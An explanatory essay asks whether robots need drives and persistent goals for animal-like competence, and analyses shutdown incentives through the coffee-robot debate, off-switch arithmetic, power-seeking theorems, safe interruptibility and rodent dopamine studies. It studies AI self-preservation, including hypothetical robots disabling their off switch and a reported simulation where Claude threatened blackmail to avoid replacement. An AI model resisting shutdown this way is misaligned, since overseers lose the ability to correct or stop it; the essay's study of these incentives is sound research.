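# Whether animal-like practical competence requires agency, drives and goal pursuit

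## What competence, drives and goals mean here

Animals find food, avoid danger and handle objects in places that weren't set up for them, and robots have recently begun to do a little of this in ordinary homes. Animals have hunger, curiosity and a body to keep alive, and some researchers think a machine with comparable skills would need counterparts of these. If they are right, this matters beyond robotics, because a machine with lasting aims of its own might also have reasons to resist shutdown or gather resources.

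### A kitchen and a yard

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot with two arms, developed by the company Physical Intelligence, that can be told to put the dishes in the sink in a kitchen it has never entered before. It cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, working for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. For the measured trials, engineers tested it in three real homes on tasks that took roughly two to five minutes. They scored the share of steps it completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about half the marks.

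Laboratory studies show parts of what a hungry rat might do in an unfamiliar yard. *Rat's response to a novelty and increased complexity of the environment* describes experiments in which rats sniffed new tunnels, climbed on top of them and hid inside. In *Volumetric spatial behaviour in rats reveals the anisotropic organisation of navigation*, the rats were mildly hungry but already knew their mazes. They settled on home bases and made excursions from them, and in one maze the way out was longer and more complex than the way back.

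Both the robot and the rat have to move through a space without a map, find hidden objects, and recognise familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar shapes. They have to take steps in a workable order, such as opening a drawer before putting a spoon in it. They also have to notice when an attempt fails, try another way, and eventually stop. The rat must also choose its own tasks. Nobody tells it to look for food, and it must weigh the food against the danger from a cat. The robot gets its task from a person and can rely on people to maintain its battery and repair it.

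Robots do this unevenly so far. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced in September 2026 that its Helix 2.5 system had completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that a comparison model without the same pretraining on human behaviour completed 9%. Only a whole task counted, and any human intervention for safety made the trial a failure, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026). Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are the company's own figures, without independent peer review. Since the system failed the other 44% of trials, such robots don't prove that competence needs no drives. Drives might matter in those trials, though more data might close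 the gap just as well.

### The terms

*Practical competence* means navigating, exploring and handling objects flexibly, at roughly an animal's level, in settings that nobody laid out in advance. A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor readings and instructions into the next action. The kitchen robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Fifty times a second, this one outputs target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and a speed for the wheels.

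An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from its start to a labelled end, and serves as a unit of training. *Reward* is a number that scores what a system did. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to increase the reward it receives. Reward in this sense is a training tool rather than something like food, and a robot can work without any reward signal once its training is over.

The *horizon* is how far into the future consequences count when behaviour is chosen or trained. A long task does not require a long horizon. A policy that copies people can work on a kitchen for fifteen minutes by repeatedly producing the short run of movements a person would probably have made next, without ever calculating what will happen in the last minute. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists goal-directedness and long-term planning as separate characteristics.

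A *drive* is an internal signal, such as hunger, that grows with a need and pushes an animal or machine to act until it has met that need. *Intrinsic motivation* is reward that a system generates for itself, for example for novelty, learning progress or control over its surroundings. Psychologists contrast it with seeking food or avoiding pain, which *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* classes as extrinsic, so hunger is a drive but not an intrinsic motivation. Curiosity can be both a drive and an intrinsic motivation. *Altered explorative strategies and reactive coping style in the FSL rat model* describes exploration of a new place as a balance between risk and benefit on one side and a "novelty-seeking drive" on the other. In a machine, a program computes intrinsic reward from the states, actions and events the machine has encountered, and it needs no advance knowledge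 of particular tasks (*Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types*).

*Self-maintenance* is activity by which a system keeps itself working, such as a robot driving to its charger. In the stronger sense that biologists apply to organisms, the system must also produce its own parts, which household robots don't do.

*Aligned with Whom* (2022) defines a goal as "a summary description of what an entity is attempting to achieve". A *task goal* is an aim that someone supplies for one task, and it ends when the task does. A *persistent goal* carries over from task to task and still steers behaviour after the instruction has ended. An *instrumental incentive* is a reason to do something, such as staying switched on, because it helps with some other goal, such as finishing a job.

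### Acting towards an outcome, and having ends of one's own

Writers disagree about what makes something an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) compares two well-known definitions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser also require an agent to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda".

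From here on, a system counts as an agent in a thin sense if it acts flexibly towards an outcome, meaning that it takes another route to the same end when one is blocked. It doesn't matter where the end came from. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) adopts a working definition on which any goal will do for any agent, and adds that stronger definitions require the goal to be in some way intrinsic. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI set a lower bar and count thermostats as agents. The definition used here excludes thermostats because they can do only one thing and so can't act flexibly.

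The thick sense requires a system to have ends of its own. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for it. The system must separate itself from its surroundings through its own activity, unlike a gas, which needs a container. It must be a source of changes in how it interacts with the world, unlike a kitten being warmed by its mother. And it must regulate that interaction by a norm it generates itself, which rules out the tremors of Parkinson's disease, because the patient's body produces them but they serve no aim. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. Its chemistry breaks down unless it keeps finding material and energy, so some directions are better than others for the bacterium itself.

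The kitchen robot does not meet this standard. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that people usually call robots agents because a frame holds their parts together and because a designer or observer finds their performance useful. If the robot drops a plate, the owner loses a plate, but the robot's continued existence is not affected. A machine could still qualify in principle, because their definition covers any self-sustaining network of processes, whatever its material, that regulates its interactions with its environment so as to keep itself going.

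The word "autonomous" tends to blur the two senses. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses it to cover both freedom from outside control and the self-generation of goals, whereas *Active Inference* (2026) points out that a robot might navigate by itself and still rely on people to set its goals. Watching the robot work will not settle which sense applies. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because it defines agency by the behaviour that was supposed to be evidence for it. A robot's success at tidying a kitchen is therefore poor evidence that it has goals of its own. A rat does have its own goals, but that is poor evidence that its skill at finding food depends on them.

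### The argument

The worry about competent robots can be put in three lines:

1. Practical competence requires persistent goals, intrinsic motivation and self-maintenance.
2. Systems with persistent goals, intrinsic motivation and self-maintenance have instrumental incentives, including incentives to avoid being switched off and to gather resources.
3. Useful robots need practical competence, so they would have these incentives too, even if their general ability were limited.

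A robot that can clear any kitchen but could not run a company or do research, for example, has limited general ability. The conclusion is surprising because people usually associate fears about shutdown with much more capable systems.

Work on artificial curiosity often starts from premise 1. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* calls intrinsic motivation "likely to be key to building autonomously intelligent systems", and *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* holds that an agent must identify goals by itself to acquire competence. The usual illustration of premise 2 is a robot sent for coffee, which cannot fetch it if someone switches it off. The general idea is called instrumental convergence, and *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) lists it among the risks of AI agency because agents may develop intermediate goals that conflict with what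 people intended.

An engineer who trains robots to copy people will deny premise 1 and cite the kitchen example. Someone who thinks that only organisms can cope with open settings accepts premise 1 but concludes that the competent robots of line 3 will not be built, because machines do not maintain themselves. A critic of premise 2 can grant that a robot has a drive to recharge and a reward for novelty, and still ask why either should give it a reason to stop people from switching it off. Those who accept both premises have to accept the conclusion.

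Premise 1 combines three requirements, so a competent robot without curiosity would show only that competence doesn't require all three. The worry would remain in a narrower form if competence still required persistent goals and those goals were enough to create the incentives. Refuting premise 1 also wouldn't make robots safe, because builders might add persistent goals for other reasons, such as convenience. The incentives would then be the result of a design choice, which is much better than having them come with the skill.

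That difference matters commercially. Market Business News cites a count of five million industrial robots at work in 2025, and factories can be arranged around their machines. BMW, for example, added barriers and partitions for its humanoid pilot. Homes are harder to rearrange. 1X advertises its NEO home robot at $20,000, with basic autonomy and remote human supervision for harder jobs. If premise 1 is false, firms could sell robots skilled enough to do housework without that supervision, and without building in any motives. If both premises hold, each gain in a robot's usefulness brings some incentive to resist control, and people would have to contain that incentive or do without the robot.

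### Three readings of "requires"

Premise 1 is true by definition if "animal-like" competence includes looking after oneself, just as some definitions of agency equate agency with self-maintenance. No robot could then be a counterexample, but a buyer would also learn nothing from the premise about machines that clear kitchens.

It can also be a claim about learning. Perhaps nothing acquires such skills without curiosity or need to push it through the early failures. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* gives an evolutionary version of this claim, in which intrinsic motivation may have evolved to build up knowledge and skills that serve survival only later. If motives are needed only for learning, they could disappear once the skill is in place. They might even have belonged to someone else, since a robot that copies people's movements benefits from the curiosity those people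 had as children.

The requirement could also mean that the motive must be present while the system acts, so that removing it would spoil the performance. Premise 2 applies to a finished robot only on this reading, unless the robot keeps learning in use, in which case learning and acting overlap. The defenders of premise 1 quoted above are talking about building systems and acquiring competence. Line 3 follows from their claims only if what learning needs is also needed for acting, and that requires separate evidence.

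### Five places a goal can sit

Saying that the kitchen robot "has the goal" of a clear kitchen doesn't specify where that goal is. It could be in the designer's intention, the training signal, the instruction, the policy's internal state or lasting memory, and each of these could affect what the robot does differently.

The engineers at Physical Intelligence set out to build a robot that is useful in real homes, and that aim shapes the data they collect and how they score trials. *Aligned with Whom* counts AI systems as agents because people design them to pursue specific goals. That is a fair description, but a goal that exists only in the designers' plans gives the robot no incentive. For example, the engineers may hope that the robot runs for ten years even if nothing in it represents that length of time.

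The training signal is narrower than the intention. Black and colleagues give the usual objective for vision-language-action models as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\big],$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation (camera images and joint positions), $\ell$ the instruction and $a_{t:t+H}$ a short run of recorded actions. Training changes the network's weights $\theta$ to make the recorded actions more probable. Their own model adds the prediction of text and uses a more elaborate measure of fit for the movements, but no term measures whether the kitchen ends up clean. Success comes in by a side door: for the second stage of training the engineers kept only successful episodes below a certain length.

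The instruction "put the dishes in the sink" gives the robot a task goal, which a person can make as large or as small as the machine can handle. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's later model π0.7 could not make toast from a single command and needed step-by-step guidance. The person had the goal of making toast, and the robot received only the next step.

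Inside the running policy there is something more like a goal of the robot's own, though a brief one. The π0.5 model first predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then predicts movements from that. With $\hat\ell$ for the subtask, and the time indices left out,

$$\pi_\theta(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell).$$

The instruction affects the movements only through the subtask, which depends on what the cameras currently show and what the person asked for. Without the instruction, the system would have no basis for choosing a subtask. Engineers can at least read the subtask. In the earlier system described in Figure's *Helix*, a slow model passes the aim to a fast one as a latent representation, a set of numbers with no plain wording, so somebody would have to investigate to find out what aim it encodes.

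Lasting memory is anything a system can write during one task and use in a later one, such as notes, stored experience or weights that keep changing. The π0.5 policy as written above has no such input. Figure likewise used one fixed set of weights per task across its 30 homes, according to Infobae, so the network that entered the last home had learned nothing from the first. Fixed weights also persist between tasks, and training could leave in them a general tendency to keep worktops clear. That tendency would amount to a persistent goal if it kept steering the robot when nobody had asked for anything. A robot with the same arms and network but no such tendency would still have a persistent goal if it stored the line "the kitchen should be clean by six" and consulted it every evening.

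## When a goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on

According to Premise 2, machines with goals and needs of their own would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. The idea comes from Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that some things, such as survival, help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

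Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to keep existing even if nobody gave it any concern for its own survival. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a person feels and sometimes resists. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would call that a drive. A robot with nothing like hunger could likewise have a reason to stay switched on.

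### The coffee argument

In 2019 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador disputed the idea that a goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, they argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one. AI systems never went through natural selection, they wrote, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed in the comments.

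Stuart Russell, the textbook author, replied with a small decision problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, with some probability "however small", and the robot has a button that disables that person. The best policy for fetching coffee then includes pressing the button, even though nobody has programmed in hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

LeCun answered that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself and you can turn it off. He said nobody sensible would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and engineers could add more terms when problems appeared. He also thought instrumental subgoals were much weaker than hardwired ones, and cited orangutans, which are intelligent and largely solitary and don't try to dominate others. Zador doubted that disabling people was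 the robot's best solution, since people would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He added that a robot too powerful to be threatened by retaliation could protect itself in many other ways, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch.

Russell answered that disabling the person was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that he wants to avoid robots nobody can switch off. On safeguards, he cited LeCun's remark that Facebook no longer maximised clicks, which he took as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. He didn't think anyone could work out the right objective in advance and install it. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that the two sides differed mainly over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting objectives right, but Russell would not be.

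LeCun's orangutan example does little to support his argument, because an animal can have no interest in ruling others and still avoid being killed. His claim about weak subgoals is more useful if we use it to ask how much a robot would gain by disabling its off switch.

### One delivery or a hundred

Suppose that before each delivery there is a 1% chance that someone switches the robot off for good. Disabling the switch removes that chance and, to begin with, costs nothing. If only one delivery counts, the robot expects 0.99 deliveries with the switch working and 1 without it. If a run of 100 counts, the chance that it is still running for delivery number $k$ is $0.99^k$, so with the switch working it expects

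$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^k \approx 62.8$$

deliveries, against 100 without it. The table adds a few variations, all in units of one delivery.

| What counts | Switch left alone | Switch disabled | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One delivery | 0.99 | 1 | Disable, by 0.01 |
| 100 deliveries | 62.8 | 100 | Disable, by 37.2 |
| One delivery, with a penalty of 1 for disabling | 0.99 | 0 | Leave |
| 100 deliveries, with a penalty of 1 | 62.8 | 99 | Disable, by 36.2 |
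| 100 deliveries, with a penalty of 40 | 62.8 | 60 | Leave |
| 100 deliveries, and a replacement robot takes over after one missed delivery | 99 | 100 | Disable, by 1 |

Russell was right that a machine does better by disabling its off switch whenever there is no penalty for doing so, even if it only has to deliver a single cup. But the machine gains very little from disabling the switch for a single cup, so almost any safeguard is enough, as LeCun argued. A penalty equal to the value of one delivery works until the run reaches 14 deliveries, when the machine starts to gain more from disabling the switch than it loses to the penalty.

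To include Zador's point about retaliation, suppose that a failed attempt to disable the switch gets the robot shut down before it delivers anything. A 2% chance of failure is then enough to make the attempt a bad idea if the robot has one delivery to make, but with 100 deliveries the chance would have to exceed 37%.

The gain of 37 appears only when a single choice gets credit for everything that follows it. If the system scores each delivery separately, the robot never has more than 0.01 to gain from any one decision about the switch, even over 100 deliveries. Engineers often set how much later rewards count with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$ for each step of delay. If the deliveries go on indefinitely, disabling the switch gains about 0.9 of a delivery when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 50 deliveries when it is 0.99.

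The last row of the table depends on the goal. If the goal is for coffee to arrive, a second robot can deliver it, so switching off the first does little to hinder the goal. Bostrom makes a similar point about software agents, which can copy themselves and so may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. This reasoning doesn't apply if the goal counts only the first robot's own deliveries, because a second robot can't make those.

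The same arithmetic applies to acquiring resources. Suppose a weak battery makes the robot miss one delivery in 20, and fetching a spare takes as long as a delivery. If the robot has time for only one delivery, fetching the spare leaves no time to bring the coffee. If it has time for 100, fetching the spare is worthwhile because the robot then makes 99 deliveries instead of 95.

### The four incentive conditions

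A system has an instrumental incentive to avoid being switched off when all four of these conditions hold:

1. Its behaviour is selected by its consequences, either by a planner that compares outcomes or by training that rewards them.
2. Being switched off lowers the score used in that selection.
3. The horizon reaches past the switch-off, so that the loss counts.
4. The system can influence whether the switch-off happens, and it has learned this or can foresee it.

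LeCun touched on the first condition late in the debate. He said that nearly all AI systems of the time were trained in advance and then carried out their task "with no regards to the objective", so they couldn't spontaneously depart from what they had learned. That is true of a policy with fixed weights, but such a policy could have learned in training to keep itself from being switched off. If training rewarded long runs of deliveries, and the robot sometimes happened to block people's way to the switch, training would have strengthened the blocking, and the finished policy would repeat it without calculating what it achieves.

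Builders can address the second condition by changing how the robot is scored. For example, they could credit it at switch-off with the deliveries it would otherwise have been expected to make, so that it would gain nothing by protecting the switch. The fourth condition fails if the robot cannot affect its switch, or if it can but has never had any experience or information connecting its actions with staying on.

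None of the four conditions mentions curiosity or self-maintenance, and none strictly requires a persistent goal. A goal limited to one task can meet all four while the task lasts, as it does for Russell's robot on its way to the coffee machine. A persistent goal can also fail to meet them. A robot might read "the kitchen should be clean by six" every evening and then copy what people usually do next, without choosing its actions by their consequences. Premise 2 is therefore wrong as it stands. Persistent goals do make the incentive more likely, since a planner that is switched off would fail at every later task, but they don't create it unless the other conditions also hold.

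Meeting the conditions gives a system a reason to stay switched on, but other reasons can outweigh it. In the row with a penalty of 40, the robot loses 37.2 deliveries by leaving its switch alone, but that is still the better choice.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In the coffee example we know the goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what can be said when we don't. They worked with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state $s$ as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

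$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R$ is the highest discounted total reward the agent can achieve under $R$, and $\mathcal D$ is the probability distribution over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine that is off for good has power 1/2, because it can only receive the off state's reward, which averages 1/2. A machine that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

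The result about shutdown comes from swapping rewards between states. Suppose a robot can end up permanently in the kitchen, in the hall or switched off, and only the final state counts. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. The off state gets the 3 in two of them, so the best policy avoids it in the other four. With 99 rooms instead of two, the best policy avoids the off state in 99% of assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general version, showing that for any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of two states produces one that doesn't. "Most reward functions" means most of these rearrangements.

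The shutdown result holds for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. With a discount factor of zero, only the next state's reward matters, and in an example from Turner and colleagues, an action that leaves more options open is then no more likely to be optimal than one that leaves fewer. This agrees with the third condition. The theorems also concern optimal policies in environments the agent can observe completely, and they give equal weight to every arrangement of rewards, including many that no engineer would choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits but expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies.

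It is also not always better to head for the more powerful position. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal twice as often. Similarly, if a hallway in a house leads to three rooms, a nearer door opens onto only two of them, and each room is equally likely to be the best one, the door is the shorter way to the best room two times out of three.

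Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that policies be optimal. Their argument covers any decision-making method that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing its parameters, such as rewards. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, used this to study what happens after training, considering every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

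Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation from which it cannot reach any state it saw in training. Training has not fixed the rewards of the states it can reach, so the swapping argument applies again. If there are $n$ states that the agent could keep returning to, and the discount factor is high enough, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. This means at least half of the goals for one such state and at least 90% for nine.

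They list the strong assumptions needed to turn this share into a probability. The agent must have learned a goal, and that goal must be a random pick from the compatible ones. A household robot in an unfamiliar kitchen is in a different position because it meets sinks and plates much like those in its training data, and what it learned about them will affect what it does. If people often switched it off during training, it also has relevant experience of that.

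### Useful to have, and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but he finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. He does find that rational choice favours options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires and allow more choices later. An agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and accumulate resources, because that would delay the milk.

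Gallow and Turner and colleagues seem to disagree partly because they count different things. In Turner and colleagues' model, being off is a single state with a single reward, while there are many states in which the machine is on. Gallow considers desires about whole ways the world could turn out, and the world can turn out in many ways after a machine is gone. When critics questioned his assumptions, Gallow said the one to contest was how he spreads probability over desires. I don't think there is a neutral way to settle this, because how common survival-seeking goals are depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

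In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) objects to Bostrom's step from the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Arguments about catastrophe also need to show that an agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity, since it might seek only a little. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show this.

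Thorstad's objection weakens predictions of catastrophe more than it weakens the worry about household robots. A robot that blocks one switch to finish its round is a problem for its owner even though it hasn't disempowered anybody. But his first point applies fully to the household robot, and the penalty of 40 is a crude version of his scruples about the bank.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this often doesn't help predict behaviour, because many options can't be ranked by power until we know what the agent wants. It helps more when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which a coffee robot does not have. But the robot's builders know what they reward, so they can check the four conditions directly and have less need for a theorem about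 random goals.

### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns by trial and error may learn to resist being switched off, even if no one planned for it. If people keep interrupting it when it is about to earn reward, it may eventually learn to disable the red button that stops it. Whether it does depends on a detail of its learning rule. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to prevent this behavior, in work announced in MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

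Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. With $r$ for the reward just received and $s'$ for the new state, the targets are

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where the $a'$ in Sarsa's target is the action the robot actually takes next. Q-learning uses the best available action instead, whatever the robot really did.

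Suppose a corridor leads to a door. Going through the door is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0, but half the time a person steps in at the door and makes the robot turn back. A detour where nobody interferes is worth 8. Without discounting, Sarsa averages the outcomes and values the corridor at 5, so the robot learns to take the detour and avoid the person. Q-learning still values the corridor at 10, because going through remains the best action at the door, so the robot keeps using the corridor.

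Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense, and that Sarsa needs only a simple change. Its learning target must use the action that the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed. They also showed that even idealised learners too powerful for any computer to run could be made safely interruptible in a broad class of environments.

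This protection applies when a person overrides the robot's next action and learning continues. Russell's switch is different because it stops the robot altogether. If the training data record a switch-off as the end of an episode with no further reward, Q-learning has no next action to maximise over, and its estimate includes the full loss of reward. Engineers who train real robots with reward therefore need to be careful about how they label stop-button presses.

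### Domesticated machines

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friedrich develop LeCun and Zador's point about evolution further. They argue that AI development resembles the breeding of domestic animals, because people decide which systems get to "reproduce" and select for traits such as friendliness and obedience. They therefore see no reason to expect the selfishness that blind natural selection produces. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry extends this to instrumental convergence. He says that no chess program resists being switched off when it is about to deliver mate, because its goal is confined to one game. He recommends that builders keep all goals conditional and limited in time, and perhaps add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. He makes an exception for systems that copy themselves and escape human control, as domestic animals sometimes go feral, because natural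 selection would then act on them.

The chess program is weaker evidence than it looks because, besides having a short horizon, it fails the fourth condition, since none of its moves affects the plug. A robot with arms may be able to reach its own switch. Boudry's proposal that a system pursue its goal "only while you are running" also needs careful wording. Russell's robot earns reward only while it is running, which is why it does better by running longer. The zero-reward rule would work if people caught every attempt to disable the switch. If they catch only one attempt in five, then over 100 deliveries disabling the switch is still worth 80 deliveries on average, against 62.8 for leaving it alone.

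*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) answers the general objection from evolution by saying that the argument never relied on evolution, because power is useful for pursuing objectives however the agent pursuing them came about. But it takes seriously a stronger form of the objection: training systems not to seek power may be fairly easy for people who try, since evolution involved no such effort. The appeal to domestication is best understood as a claim of this kind. It gives a reason to think builders can prevent the four conditions from all holding at once, if they test for the right things.

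Boudry also discusses a simulation in which Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, played an email agent at a fictional company. When Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it, it threatened to reveal his affair. Boudry attributes this to the model continuing a story in line with its training data. If he is right, a machine with no incentive to resist shutdown can still do so by imitating characters who would. Checking the four conditions would not reveal this, so a robot whose planner is a language model needs a separate check.

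Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, thinks people should expect to manage such incentives rather than eliminate them. He borrows Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity: if you want a house, you need bricks and beams, though nothing in the bricks aims at being a house. Similarly, when people impose a goal on a machine and it pursues that goal over a long period in a particular environment, it may need to stay on or acquire resources. Nobody has to intend this, and on his account it isn't a malfunction.

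If a machine's need to stay switched on depends on its goal and its planning horizon, though, changing either can remove that need, and Fourie suggests shortening planning horizons for this reason. A shorter horizon would barely affect the performance of a robot that fetches coffee, because each delivery can be scored separately. It would reduce performance more in a job where early steps produce results only days later.

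## What animals can still do when drives are removed or satisfied

Premise 1 takes animals as its model. A hungry, curious rat is good at finding food. Psychologists have tested whether the hunger and curiosity are part of that skill by removing a drive, leaving out the reward or making a food disgusting, and then checking what the animal can still do.

Robert Woodworth introduced the word "drive" into psychology in the early twentieth century. He borrowed it from machines such as the automobile, where it meant the energy supply that sets the machine moving. He thought drives activate mechanisms, some innate and some learned, which then steer what the animal does (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019). If drives only switch skills on and choose among them, a person's instructions could do the same for a robot. But drives might also be needed to build those skills, either as the animal grows up or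 as its species evolves.

### Mice that starve beside food

The most drastic experiments use mice that cannot make dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other and that affects movement, learning and motivation. Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, disabled the gene for an enzyme needed to make dopamine. They restored the gene in the neurons that make noradrenaline, a related chemical, so that only dopamine was missing. A few weeks after birth the mice became inactive and stopped eating. Palmiter (2008), in *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors*, reports that without treatment such mice starve by four weeks of age, even with tasty food within reach.

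Zhou and Palmiter then injected the mice with L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Within minutes the mice were moving about and eating more than normal mice. The brain circuits for feeding had evidently developed without dopamine. The effect of one injection lasts about ten hours, and mice injected regularly grow almost normally.

The untreated mice seem to register that they need food. In *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents* (2004), researchers used injections to make such mice short of usable sugar. Their blood sugar adjusted in roughly the normal way, so their bodies had detected the shortage, but unlike normal mice, they didn't eat. *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease* notes that they also still prefer sugar water to plain water. They seem to lack the step from needing or liking food to going and getting it.

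*Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards* (Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues, 2005) tested whether these mice could still learn. A mouse that hardly moves can't show what it knows, so the researchers gave the mice caffeine, which gets them moving and eating without adding dopamine. They then put the mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm.

The mice on caffeine chose arms at random, but ate all the food whenever they happened to enter the correct one. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006) reports that these mice took about three times as long to approach the food as mice on L-dopa. When the researchers later gave the caffeine group L-dopa, the mice preferred the correct arm on the first day. This means they had learned where the food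 was while on caffeine, even though their choices had not shown it.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge concluded in *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on this experiment, that dopamine is needed for "wanting" a reward, but not for liking it or learning about it. That fits the idea that drives switch skills on, since the mice knew the way to the food but needed something to make them use that knowledge.

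### A lever that the mice did not learn

The 2006 experiment makes this conclusion less certain. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues gave ten dopamine-deficient mice L-dopa and trained them for seven days, until they could press levers and collect pellets. During this training, either of two levers delivered food. Afterwards, only the lever under a pair of blinking lights did, and pressing the other one switched both levers off for 20 seconds. Five of the mice did this second task on L-dopa and five on caffeine, for 12 daily sessions.

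The L-dopa mice learned to prefer the lever that delivered pellets. The caffeine mice did not, and they took longer and longer to collect their pellets. To find out whether they had learned anything without showing it, the researchers gave every mouse L-dopa for another 12 sessions. This time the mice that had been on caffeine learned gradually, as beginners would, rather than succeeding at once. They learned somewhat faster than the original L-dopa group, so they may have learned a little while on caffeine.

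Mice on caffeine learned about an arm of a maze but not about a lever. Robinson and colleagues suggest that this was because of the delay between pressing the lever and reaching the food. Mice on L-dopa pressed the lever and went straight to the food, arriving in under five seconds on average. Mice on caffeine pressed it, wandered around the chamber and eventually came across the pellet, perhaps too late to connect the two. The researchers also consider a simpler explanation, that the mice didn't care enough about the food to work for it.

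If the delay was the cause, motivation helped learning by keeping the action close in time to its result. A drive can do this, but so can an engineer training a robot, for instance by scoring each attempt as soon as it ends.

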